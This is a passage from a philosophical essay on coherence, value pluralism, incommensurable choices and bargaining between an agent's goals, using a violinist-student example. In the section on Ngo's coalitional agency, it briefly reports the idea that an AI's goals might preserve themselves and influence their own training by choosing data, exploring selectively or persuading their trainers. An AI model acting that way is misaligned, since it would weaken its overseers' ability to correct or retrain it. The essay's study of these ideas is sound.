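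He added that even a perfect maximizer could do anything. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana in the morning, a carrot at noon and an apple in the evening, and thought three pence a fair price, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. An observer can always find some utility function that fits an agent's behavior, so we can't predict anything from the claim that the agent maximizes expected utility unless we also know what sort of thing it values.

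### Pressure from the inside

Katja Grace answered this last point in the 2021 AI Impacts article that described the creature with red and blue balls. She agreed that any behaviour could be coherent for some agent, but argued that what matters is whether it is coherent given the agent's actual preferences. She compared two parked cars, one with a couple chatting happily inside and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but only the second couple has a reason to change something, and sooner or later their car will probably move.

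In another of her examples, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Unless the assistant wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, and not just a good membership at a low price, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to weigh quality against price more consistently. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

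Grace didn't claim that this pressure is irresistible. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and have not managed it. She also conceded in a note to the article that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

An incoherent person's valuations may not even imply that losing money is bad. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, will exchange $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without regarding either exchange as a loss. Her valuations imply that $1 is as good as $2, and by repeating the exchanges she could conclude that any sum is as good as any other. If so, losing money isn't bad by her own standards, and she has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Similarly, the academic regards having $60 less as a loss, but she also regarded each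 of the three trades as an improvement. It isn't clear why she should trust her judgement of the whole over her judgements of the steps.

In practice she probably would, and with good reason. She is much surer that she would rather have $60 than not than she is of what prestige is worth, so she revises the shakier judgement. This answer depends on her holding some judgements more firmly than others. People nearly always do, but that is an assumption about their psychology that doesn't follow from the axioms.

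### One decision at a time

Defenders of a single ranking also assume that the agent has one set of preferences to make consistent. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, challenges this with experiments in which people's preferences changed depending on what they were asked. In one, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with fifteen days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with five. Most chose the higher salary. The experimenters also asked what salary would make a job with five days' holiday and the $31,500 job equally good. Most students named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday.

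Kim takes such results to mean that people often construct their preferences for the decision in hand. Demanding coherence across all possible decisions would require them to evaluate every possible outcome in complete detail, including owning a donkey in a blue hat, which no human mind can do. Gustafsson partly answers this by pointing out that a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, only a method for adding any two. He thinks a person with complete preferences likewise needs only a method for comparing options when they come up. Such a method would remove the need to store every comparison, but the students' method gave different answers to what was, in effect, the same question.

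On Kim's own view, an agent adopts a goal for each decision. The goal fixes what matters in that decision and how much, and the agent's preferences need only be coherent relative to it. The violinist might give most weight to music when she plans a concert season and to her friends when she plans a holiday, and be coherent both times.

This sounds too lenient. Someone who has decided to care only about money could be indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even if one came with a guaranteed flogging. Kim replies that choosing a goal is itself a decision, and this person has made it badly, since by his own standards he would do better with a goal that took pain into account. At a higher level, one can also ask whether the goals a person adopts for related decisions fit together. Kim calls people who fail this test "flip-floppers", and is unsure how far it is reasonable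 to ask them to stop.

Kim also mentions experiments in which preference reversals disappeared once the experimenters put people through an actual money pump. The pump joined several choices into one problem, and people who didn't want to lose money had to find a single strategy for all of them. This suggests that money pumps give an agent a reason to be consistent mainly across choices that somebody, or bad luck, could chain together at its expense. The violinist's concert season and her holiday draw on the same free hours, so she has some reason to weigh them together, but much less reason to make either fit her views on donkeys.

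### How many final goals?

The critic had hoped that an argument for consistency would also be an argument for having fewer final goals. The academic's case shows why it isn't. She can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. Suppose her utility is the sum of her salary, counted as one point for every $500 above $5,000, and some number of points for prestige:

| Prestige points: full, associate, assistant | Total: full, associate, assistant | Ranking |
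|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5, 0 | 3, 2.5, 2 | Full, associate, assistant |
| 1.8, 1.5, 0 | 1.8, 2.5, 2 | Associate, assistant, full |
| 1.5, 0.2, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 2 | Assistant, full, associate |

Each row is a consistent ranking that the dean can't exploit, and in each she still cares about both salary and prestige. She could also break the circle by caring only about salary, but then she would have to reverse two of her preferences instead of one.

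Having a single final goal wouldn't guarantee a complete ranking either. A person who lived only for music might be unable to rank a life of performing against a life of composing.

The violinist already satisfies all four axioms when she divides her free hours between practice and friends, so the arguments give her reason to change only where she has no ranking, as with the two careers. If Gustafsson is right, she has to decide how much medicine is worth to her relative to music. Any answer would satisfy him, including that medicine is worth nothing to her.

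## Value pluralism and choices without a common scale

A value pluralist might tell the student that she hasn't overlooked anything when she can't say how much medicine is worth relative to music. Perhaps the two are good in different ways that have no common measure. If so, she could invent a number to satisfy Gustafsson, but she would learn nothing from it about either career. Pluralists also think she can choose sensibly without a number.

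Suppose that during her biology degree she comes to want to treat sick people for its own sake. She now has two final goals, and each would lead her to a different career.

### One basic value or several

Almost everyone agrees that music, health and knowledge are worth having. Non-foundational pluralists think each is valuable because it contributes to a single, more basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between painting a picture, which produces some units of beauty, and reading a book, which produces some units of knowledge. A monist can convert both into units of the basic value, such as well-being, and compare the totals.

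Foundational pluralists deny that there is a single basic value into which different values could be converted. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that whatever is good is good in some particular way. A book can be bad to read, bad for teaching philosophy or bad for children, but she could make no sense of the claim that it was "just plain" bad.

The student's two final goals don't settle this dispute, because a hedonist can agree that she has both. Pluralists therefore need an argument about value as well as a description of what people want.

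Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, held that ultimate ends such as liberty and equality are themselves at odds, so people cannot fully realize them all. If parents are free to leave their children whatever they like, for example, some children will start life much richer than others. The student's shortage of time is a milder problem, which even a hedonist has, since nobody can enjoy every pleasure.

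In his earlier work Berlin added that these conflicts have no rational solution. His reasoning, as Blum (2023) explains in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, was that if two ends share no standard of comparison, it makes no sense to ask which is better, so people can only end the conflict by following their own preferences. Berlin considered this tragic, but also thought it was why freedom of choice matters so much.

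The claim that some ends conflict with others is much easier to accept than the claim that reason can't settle these conflicts. Blum points out that parliaments constantly weigh liberty against equality when they set economic policy, and that their debates would be pointless if every answer were arbitrary. Berlin seems to have partly given up the stronger claim in a later essay with the philosopher Bernard Williams.

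### Regretting the right choice

Williams and Michael Stocker argued for pluralism from the fact that people can reasonably regret a choice they know was right. The argument has three steps:

1. Someone can choose the better option and still have good reason to regret losing the other.
2. If there were only one basic value, the better option would simply offer more of it, and would lack nothing that the worse one could have supplied.
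3. Nobody has good reason to regret getting more of the only thing that matters, so there must be more than one basic value.

Blum describes a mayor who decides to build a highway through a forest. The mayor is right that it will relieve traffic and improve people's lives, but she regrets losing the forest. Shorter journeys may outweigh the trees, but they don't replace them. She would have nothing to regret if she had chosen twenty pounds over ten.

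One monist reply is that a person who recognizes only one value can still feel regret. Thomas Hurka imagined a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. A hedonist should choose the ten, but can still be sorry that the first person gets nothing. Pluralists answer that whose pleasure it is doesn't matter morally to a hedonist. She can feel sorry for the first person, or wish she hadn't had to choose, but she can't think that her choice sacrificed a separate moral value. This is true, but a monist may be content to have explained the feeling.

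Ole Moen suggested we regret losing the lesser good only because we are attached to it. Blum replies that an observer with no attachment to the forest would also see that something had been lost. But a monist could say the observer is making the same mistake as the mayor, so this reply will mainly persuade people who already have pluralist intuitions.

A monist can also follow Mill and say that a single value comes in different qualities. The pleasure of playing a quartet is quite unlike the pleasure of seeing a patient recover, and a docter who gave up music could miss the first kind. This view explains regret well, but the monist then has to explain why these are two qualities of one value rather than two values. Blum calls this a serious challenge but concludes that this version of monism can answer the argument from regret.

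Even if the argument from regret succeeds, it doesn't show that the options can't be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes someone who clearly prefers vanilla, chooses two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate, and still misses the chocolate. The student's earlier utility function, √v + √f, also leaves room for regret. If she splits her twenty free hours evenly instead of practising for all of them, she gains about 3.2 from friendship and loses about 1.3 from music. She is right to split them, but the loss is still real. Regret is therefore a reason to include both goals in her utility function, but no reason to think that she can't have a utility function.

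### The small-improvement argument

A different argument is needed to show that some options can't be ranked. Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

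The student's case has the same structure. When a hundred pounds a year failed to settle her choice between the orchestra and medicine, it showed that her preferences were incomplete. But she might lack a preference only because she hasn't thought hard enough. Raz's claim is about the careers themselves, and would hold even if she had thought it all through. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument in steps, which are given here for the student:

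1. As a career for her, the orchestra is neither better nor worse than medicine.
2. The orchestra with a £100 raise is better than the orchestra without it.
3. The orchestra with the raise is still not better than medicine.
4. If the orchestra and medicine were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
5. So the orchestra is neither better than medicine, nor worse, nor equally good.

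Every comparison has to be in the same respect. We can't judge the raise by what it adds to her income and the careers by the sense of purpose they would give her.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the first three steps. A critic could say that medicine is better, or worse, and the student doesn't know it. Chang replies with an example. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Ignorance is unlikely here, because nobody is in a better position than you to say how they taste to you now.

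This is less clear for careers, since the student can't try forty years of each. Chang argues that the student doesn't need certainty. Someone on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen light that going back would be unreasonable. But Chang accepts that higher stakes require more confidence, and the stakes are high in choosing a career. The dessert example shows that a choice can have this structure without ignorance, but the student may still not know how the careers compare.

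The dessert example also involves only one value, tastiness. The small-improvement argument could therefore succeed even if monism were true, just as the argument from regret could succeed even if every option could be placed in a single ranking. Pluralism and incomparability often go together, but they need separate arguments.

### Is "better" just vague?

Another reply is that the word "better" is vague. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. John Broome and others think it can likewise be neither true nor false that one career is better than another.

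The two utility functions used earlier for the student's preferences show how this could work. In both, the orchestra job has a utility of 10 and a £100 raise adds 1, but medicine has a utility of 8 in one and 12 in the other. If both functions are acceptable ways to make "better" precise, it is definitely true that the raise improves the orchestra job, but indefinite whether the orchestra job is better than medicine, with or without the raise.

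Chang thinks this makes hard choices too easy. If it were merely indefinite which career was better, the student could choose arbitrarily, and agonizing would be odd. Luke Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, replies that people agonize over other choices too. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance but kept searching, partly to reassure himself that he wasn't making an expensive mistake. It would be even more natural for the student to keep thinking about her career, so her agonizing doesn't rule out vagueness.

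Broome also tried to prove that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his proof relies on. Vagueness is still an attractive explanation because we already know that many words are vague.

On either view, the student can have firm answers to some questions about the two careers. Adapting a puzzle by Caspar Hare, suppose that she must choose between two gambles on a coin:

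| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Orchestra, £100 raise | Medicine, £100 raise |
| Y | Medicine, no raise | Orchestra, no raise |

X seems better because it gives her the same chance of each career and an extra £100 whichever she gets. But X is not an improvement on Y under either result of the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X gives her the better-paid orchestra job instead of medicine, and if it lands tails, X gives her better-paid medicine instead of the orchestra. Hare thinks she should take X anyway, and X has the higher expected utility under both utility functions. Under the first, X has an expected utility of (11 + 9)/2 = 10 and Y has 9. Under the second, X has 12 and Y has 11.

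### Comparing without a unit

Sidgwick thought that choosing rationally between conflicting considerations always requires a further principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, he assumed that this principle must be more general and better supported than the considerations in conflict. If two such principles conflict, the agent needs another one above them, and so on up to a single ultimate principle.

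Williams called it "utterly baseless" to assume that two considerations can be rationally weighed against each other only in terms of a common one. A town council can weigh the beauty of a bridge against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of saving. Chang adds that one thing can be better than another even if they have no common unit. A lifetime's achievement does more for a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although nobody can say how many slices it is worth.

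Chang does think that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a "covering value". Suppose that a philosophy department is choosing between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. It should hire the first because she has more philosophical talent, a covering value that includes both originality and a sense of history. Many covering values have no name, such as whatever we have in mind when we weigh justice against mercy.

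Blum objects that one can always ask why a particular covering value is the right one to use, such as why the department should hire for philosophical talent and not musical talent. He suspects that such questions lead to a single covering value above all the others, which looks a lot like monism. To remain pluralists, people who accept covering values must hold that the covered values are more basic. That is at least possible, since originality doesn't seem to be good only because it is part of philosophical talent.

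### Chang on commitment

The student's covering value is how good each career would be for her, and by that standard neither is better. Chang thinks they are still comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". When one option is better, the difference in value is in its favour, and when two are equally good, there is no difference in value. When they are on a par, there is a difference, but it is in neither's favour. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is thorough but derivative.

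The careers are incomparable in the sense used so far, since a small raise doesn't settle the choice. Chang calls options incomparable only if no comparison holds between them at all. To show that very different things can still be comparable, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could begin with Michelangelo and end with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. If one sculptor in the line is comparable with Mozart, the slightly more creative one before surely is too, and so on back to Michelangelo.

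Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is a vague word. By similar reasoning, one could take a heap of sand, remove one grain at a time, and conclude that a single grain is a heap. Chang's argument is therefore less secure than it looks, although parity may still exist.

If the careers are on a par, Chang thinks the student can create a reason to choose one. She might commit herself to treating the sick, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause, and this could give her more reason to become a doctor than a musician. Or she might drift into medicine because it would please her parents. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, and says that many law students are drifters.

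Elson is suspicious of reasons created in this way. If he promises someone £10, he creates a reason to pay it by changing the facts, since there is now a promise. Chang's student, however, gets a new reason just by willing it. Chang limits this power to options that are already on a par, so nobody can use it to create a good reason for murder. Elson thinks this limit doesn't explain how the power works.

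The practical benefits of commitment that Schmidtz described don't support Chang's argument, since the student could get them just as well by committing to a career she had picked by flipping a coin.

### Raz on eligible options

Raz thought the student could choose without a new reason. His *Incommensurability and agency* (1999) contrasts two conceptions of human action. In the "rationalist" conception, people typically choose the option they think is supported by the strongest reasons. In the "classical" conception, which he preferred, reasons rule out some options and make the rest eligible, and people then simply choose among those. The student has good reasons to be a musician and good reasons to be a doctor. Whichever she chooses, she can explain what is good about it, even if she can't explain why she didn't choose the other.

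Suppose that a pear and a banana are incomparable and you want the pear. Raz held that wanting the pear isn't a reason to have it, but does make choosing it rational. Chang objects that if wanting the pear matters, you should have counted that desire when you compared the fruits, and the pear would then have come out better. Raz can answer that the pear's taste is reason enough to eat it, and that wanting it only explains why you took it rather than the banana.

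This answer is convincing for choices between fruit but less so for moral choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who needed him. If he left, he would owe her a better explanation than "both options were eligible and I chose one." The student's choice is more like choosing fruit, as long as nobody is relying on her to become a doctor.

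Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On his view, they think companionship isn't the sort of thing to exchange for money, but they need not think it is worth more than any sum. He thought someone who saw it as exchangeable for money would not be capable of that kind of companionship. The student could damage her friendships in the same way if she quoted her friends an hourly rate. But she still has to divide her week between them and the violin, and friends usually accept that.

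### Richardson on specifying ends

Chang and Raz mostly take the options as given, but Henry Richardson thought that people can also reason about the ends themselves. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) distinguished such reasoning from applying a rule and from looking for a means to an end. The ends we start with are not exact rules that cover every possible action, so we can say more precisely what they involve.

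The student might begin with two vague ends, making music and treating the sick. On reflection, she may find that what she loves in music is playing difficult pieces with other people, and that she doesn't mind whether anyone pays her. She might also find that she wants to look after the same patients for years, which she could do in a small practice with regular hours. She could then be a doctor who plays in a quartet on Thursdays, without ever having to compare the value of music with that of medicine.

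But she could also cheat. If she misses her best friend's birthday for a rehearsal, she might specify friendship so that it only requires sending a card. Richardson's safeguard is what he called *practical coherence* (1994), in which a person's norms support one another instead of all depending on a few principles at the top. He thought Sidgwick was wrong to expect the most general principles to have the most authority. Eugene Garver, reviewing *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes Richardson's claim that "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest". If the student is surer that a card wasn't enough than she is of any theory of friendship, she should reject the new specification.

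Richardson holds that the person deliberating, not an ultimate principle, decides when to stop. Garver notes that this may not always be welcome, because she can revise her ends again later.

Some conflicts between goals also remain however precisely the goals are specified. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) imagines planning dinner and a film, but the acceptable films run from six to ten, exactly when the restaurants are open. He has to give up either dinner or the film, and on his theory instrumental rationality doesn't determine which.

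### Is practical coherence a weaker kind of utility function?

Tenenbaum's standard of coherence is clearly weaker than requiring a utility function. On his theory, each end has its own ranking of options. Adding truffles improves the meal he makes for his cousin but reduces his savings, and no rule combines the two rankings into a complete one. He can still prefer an option that is better for every end, such as two good football seats for himself and his child at $30 over one distant seat at $50. He must also take sufficient means to his ends and revise them if they are incompatible. This is close to coherence in the weak sense, which requires only that an agent not defeat its own aims.

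Richardson's practical coherence is a different standard from having a utility function, and neither guarantees the other. The creature that always values a red ball at twelve blue ones has a utility function, but its two values don't support each other. The doctor's values might support each other very well. Perhaps playing in a quartet has taught her to listen, which helps her with patients, and her patients have given her a reason to keep her evenings free from paid work. But she may still be unable to rank this life against one in an orchestra.

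A decision theorist could reply that the student has weighed her ends without admitting it, so perhaps they shared a common scale all along. Suppose she has twenty free hours and spends ten on the violin and ten with her friends. If her utility is a√v + √f, where v and f are the hours spent on the violin and with friends, and a is the relative weight she gives the violin, her choice implies that a is 1. If she had chosen sixteen hours of violin and four with friends, a would be 2.

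But an observer can work out the number *a* only after she has chosen. The *Moral Reasoning* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options commensurable for deliberation only if a single dimension of value can represent the considerations on both sides before the choice, or at least independently of it. On Richardson's account, she need not have had any such number to consult when she decided what her music and her friendships required, since the number followed from her decision.

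The difference matters when her circumstances change. If her free time falls from twenty hours a week to eight and *a* is fixed at 1, she should spend four hours on each. But if a serious quartet needs six hours of practice, she could not keep one going on four. She may have to reconsider what she wants from music and whether playing duets at home would be enough. A decision theorist could add the six-hour minimum to her utility function, but only after she had decided that she wanted a quartet.

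The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they settle a conflict between vague ends. Richardson denies that a rational agent must begin with a common measure. Once the student has made her ends definite, she may well be able to describe her trade-offs with a utility function and maximize it.

Suppose, though, that no version of medicine leaves her enough time for music, and she becomes a doctor. A year later the orchestra offers her the job again, for £100 more than before. On Raz's view, she may accept if the orchestra is still eligible, although she now has patients and half-finished training to consider. On Chang's view, she also has a reason to refuse if she is still committed to medicine, but not if she merely drifted into it. Neither view requires her to have worked out what the violin was worth, and both allow her to refuse the job and still be sorry not to play.

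## Several goals in one agent: weighted sums, bargaining and coalitions

Suppose the student keeps both music and friendship as final goals, and has made them as definite as she can. She still has to decide how to spend the summer. She could go to a music festival, where she would play all day and hardly see her friends. She could travel with her friends and leave the violin at home. Or she could stay in town and do a moderate amount of both. If she can't decide, she will spend the summer doing neither, which scores zero on each goal.

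| Option | Music | Friendship | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: festival | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Y: travel | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Z: stay in town | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 |

If she adds the two numbers, she will choose the festival or the trip. If she multiplies them, she will stay in town, unless she is willing to toss a coin, which gives a higher product than any of the three plans. (The product for the coin toss comes from multiplying the average gains. Averaging the products of X and Y would give only 10.) Each rule has a famous theorem supporting it. Ngo thinks that neither rule is enough and that an agent's goals need standing procedures for making decisions together.

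### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was asking how to combine the interests of different people, but the mathematics works just as well for the goals of one person. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions, which come to this when applied to goals:

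1. Each goal ranks prospects in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every goal, the agent likes it at least as much. If it is also better for some goal, the agent prefers it.

It follows that the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the goals' utilities. With m for music and f for friendship,

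W = am + bf

where a and b are positive numbers.

The proof first shows that W depends only on m and f, because the agent is indifferent between any two prospects that serve both goals equally well. A fair coin toss between two prospects is worth the average of the two, both on each goal's scale and on the agent's. So at the midpoint between any two pairs of values for m and f, W must be the average of its values at those pairs. W must therefore be linear, equal to am + bf plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The weights a and b are positive because the agent prefers whatever helps one goal without hurting the other.

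No choice of weights will make the student stay in town. If music has a weight of w and friendship 1 − w, the festival scores 1 + 9w and the trip scores 10 − 9w. The better of these is always at least 5.5, and staying in town scores 5. Ruling out that choice makes sense, because tossing a coin between the festival and the trip would give each goal 5.5 on average instead of 5. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which discusses an AI that acts on behalf of everyone, makes the general point that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead to a choice that is bad for every member.

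The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. As Greaves notes, multiplying a utility function of this kind by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so the preferences don't establish that 10 units of music are as much as 10 units of friendship. There is also a long dispute about whether such numbers measure people's well-being. That dispute matters less for goals, which presumably have no well-being of their own, but the student still needs some basis for choosing her weights.

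### Nash's argument for multiplying

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash found a rule that doesn't need weights. He imagined two people who can gain by cooperating but will each get some fallback if they fail to agree. He proposed four conditions on a fair settlement. It should waste nothing. It should treat the two alike if their positions are alike. It shouldn't change if we measure one person's utility in different units. And removing options that the two wouldn't have settled on anyway should make no difference. Only one rule meets all four, which is to maximize the product of the gains over the fallback:

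(m − m₀)(f − f₀)

Here m₀ and f₀ are what each side gets without an agreement.

The condition about units solves the student's problem with weights, because a goal can't get more of her time merely by being recorded in larger numbers. Suppose she has twenty free hours a week and the utility of v hours of violin is √v, but someone has recorded the utility of f hours with friends as 2√f instead of √f. Maximizing the sum gives four hours to the violin and sixteen to her friends. Maximizing the product gives ten hours to each, as it would without the 2.

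But the bargain now depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose that if the student fails to decide about the summer, she will play at home, which is worth 4 to music and still nothing to friendship. The best bargain is then a lottery with a 13 in 18 chance of the festival. The expected value is 7.5 for music and 3.5 for friendship, so each gains 3.5 over its fallback. Music gets more simply because its fallback is better.

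It isn't obvious that a goal deserves more for this reason. Allport's miser, for example, buys nothing if he can't decide what to buy, which fully satisfies his thrift. So Nash's rule would give thrift a strong position against all his other goals. Before bargaining can help him, he needs a better way to choose the fallback than asking what would happen if he couldn't decide.

### Preferring a coin toss to either prize

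Nash's rule conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires an agent to ignore whatever two prospects have in common. The festival and the trip both have a product of 10, so under Nash's rule the student is indifferent between them. By independence, she should still be indifferent if she mixes each with an equal chance of the trip. But Nash's rule ranks the first mixture, the coin toss, above the second, which is the trip for certain, because their products are 30.25 and 10.

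An ordinary maximizer of expected utility can like gambling. If its utility is the square of its money, it prefers an even chance of $0 or $2, with an expected utility of 2, to a sure $1, with a utility of 1. But it can't prefer the gamble to a sure $2, the better of the two outcomes, whereas the student prefers her coin toss to both of the things she might win.

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant accepts this consequence and rejects the axiom. He calls his alternative "geometric rationality". Roughly, an agent is geometrically rational if it ranks prospects by

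E[m]ᵖ × E[f]¹⁻ᵖ

where E[m] and E[f] are the expected gains of the two goals and p is the share of influence that music has. If p is 1, only music counts and the agent is an ordinary maximizer, so Garrabrant has widened the usual definition of rationality and not replaced it. *On The Independence Axiom*, which also considers life without the axiom, describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial, though Thornley and Bales would disagree about completeness and continuity.

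Garrabrant's defence uses a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be wonderful for him and about as good as Boston for her. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his story if California is worth 10 to Bob and 2 to Alice:

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
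|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.4 | 2 | 16.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |

If California were out of the question from the start, they would choose Boston over Atlanta. When the California job is possible, they plan to go to Atlanta if it falls through, because the chance of the job already favors Bob. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference between the two cities.

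Now suppose the offer doesn't come, and somebody invites them to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they started afresh, they would pay, and end up a penny worse off than if they had planned on Boston all along. Garrabrant says that they will instead keep to the plan, even though the California job is gone, because they care about fairness across everything that might have happened.

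The student needs the same firmness. Suppose her coin lands on the festival. If she consults the table again, the festival has a product of 10 and another toss has 30.25, so she will pay a little to toss again, and then again. She can avoid this only through resolute choice, by letting the first toss settle the matter. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should consider only the options it still has will object to this, as in the case of the academic and the dean.

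One of Garrabrant's readers suggested that the couple can keep both their fairness and the axiom by counting "Atlanta after missing the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job". That works, but the more finely an agent may divide its outcomes, the less the axiom forbids. Another reader thought Bob should compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed, if the couple could do so efficiently, but he had chosen a decision too large for that.

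In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that under Harsanyi's rule, giving an indivisible good to one person outright is just as good as tossing a coin for it, although the toss gives both people a fair chance. According to Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Harsanyi answered that a lottery doesn't produce an equal distribution, because only one person ends up with the good. He also argued that a planner who finds it morally easier to leave the decision to a coin is fooling himself, since he is free to ignore the result.

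The first answer is more convincing when the goals belong to one person. Bob may resent having had no chance of Boston, but it is odd to think that friendship has a grievance against the student. If there will be another summer, taking turns is also a better way for her to be even-handed than flipping a coin. She can go to the festival this year and travel next year, which gives each goal 11 over the two years and a product of 121, against 40 for two festivals (20 × 2). Taking turns involves no chance, so it breaks no axiom. The case for a coin is strongest when she can't take turns, as with a choice between two careers.

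### Ngo's coalitions

Nash's rule selects an outcome. Ngo wants to know what sort of agent results when goals go on living together for years. In *Coalitional agency*, his post from 2024, he makes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals act like subagents that pursue their own interests, understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of systematizing its values, that is, of making them simpler and broader. This goal bargains with the others, and the bargaining shapes how they change.
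- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect how strong each goal's position is and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

Ngo acknowledges that requiring a goal to understand its situation is demanding. He finds this plausible for something as large as a worldview, but less plausible for smaller parts of a mind. He also grants that it is unclear whether an AI's goals could bargain over their own future, since training may change them without their consent. He replies that an AI might gain some control by choosing or creating its training data, by exploring selectively, or by persuading the people in charge of its training.

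Binding agreements are the hardest part, because nobody outside the agent enforces them. Suppose the student promised herself at fifteen that she would always make time for music. She now knows far more and could easily decide that the promise was a mistake. Ngo tentatively answers that if she ignores her past self, she can hardly expect her future self to respect her. He hopes that many agents would settle on keeping such promises for this reason, but he hasn't shown that they would. He adds that old promises often become easier to keep, since an adult with a salary can afford what a fifteen-year-old had to save up for.

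His picture does fit some familiar cases. Childhood goals often keep some influence over adults who have long had more sophisticated ones. The United States began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

### Markets, auctions and votes

In 2025 Ngo argued that a weighted sum can't build in fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob, now two separate agents, each value every extra cake as much as the last. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum, it will give all the cakes to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it will be indifferent to who gets them, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give them all to one person. The student's sums have the same weakness. The festival and the trip are tied at 11, so the offer of a free T-shirt at the festival would make her choose it. If the festival then improved from 10 to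 12 for music, she would go every summer, and friendship would get 1 each time. Under Nash's rule she would still use a lottery, with about a 51% chance of the festival.

A weighted sum also requires somebody to know the utilities. If the only way to learn them is to ask, each side has a reason to exaggerate. Ngo therefore looks for "incentive-compatible" procedures, in which each participant does best by following the rules honestly. His favourite example is children sharing a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Similarly, one of the student's goals could divide the weeks of the summer into two sets and the other could pick one.

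He thinks goals should bargain over procedures like this rather than outcomes, because the agent can't foresee every decision it will face. For example, each goal might control one type of decision, or one goal might choose which of the others to put in charge. His more detailed proposal has three parts.

Prediction markets would determine what the agent believes. Subagents would bet on questions such as whether the conductor will offer the student a solo, and those that predicted well would gain influence.

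Auctions among subagents would decide what the agent does. Subagents would bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward, because a plan often fails unless one subagent controls all of it. In theory, none would bid more than it expected to earn, which discourages subagents from exaggerating what they can achieve. One reader doubted this, because a subagent might overbid now to mislead the others and profit later.

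The agent would decide what it values by voting, because no later event can show that a value was correct and so settle a bet on it. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each voter's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. If music and friendship have one vote each, this is the coin toss between the festival and the trip. If someone then proposed a plan worth 6 to each, both would switch their votes to it, because the coin toss is worth only 5.5 to each on average. Neither would switch to staying in town. Ngo notes one drawback: voters have a reason to start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

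Ngo conjectures that ordinary maximizers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this arrangement. Even if they did, it would have drawbacks, because an organization tends to become slow and dysfunctional when every part has a say in every decision. He suggests that a coalition would need either clear boundaries between its members or an occasional reorganization that they could trust.

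### Could one maximizer do the same job?

One critic thought that Ngo's cake example was inconsistent with its own assumptions. If Alice values every cake equally, she will accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes, with none otherwise. Before they know whose cakes will be cheaper to make, she and Bob could agree to give all the cakes to whoever's turn out cheaper, and both would expect to gain. If each extra cake were worth less to them than the last, a weighted sum would divide the cakes anyway, just as it divides the student's free hours.

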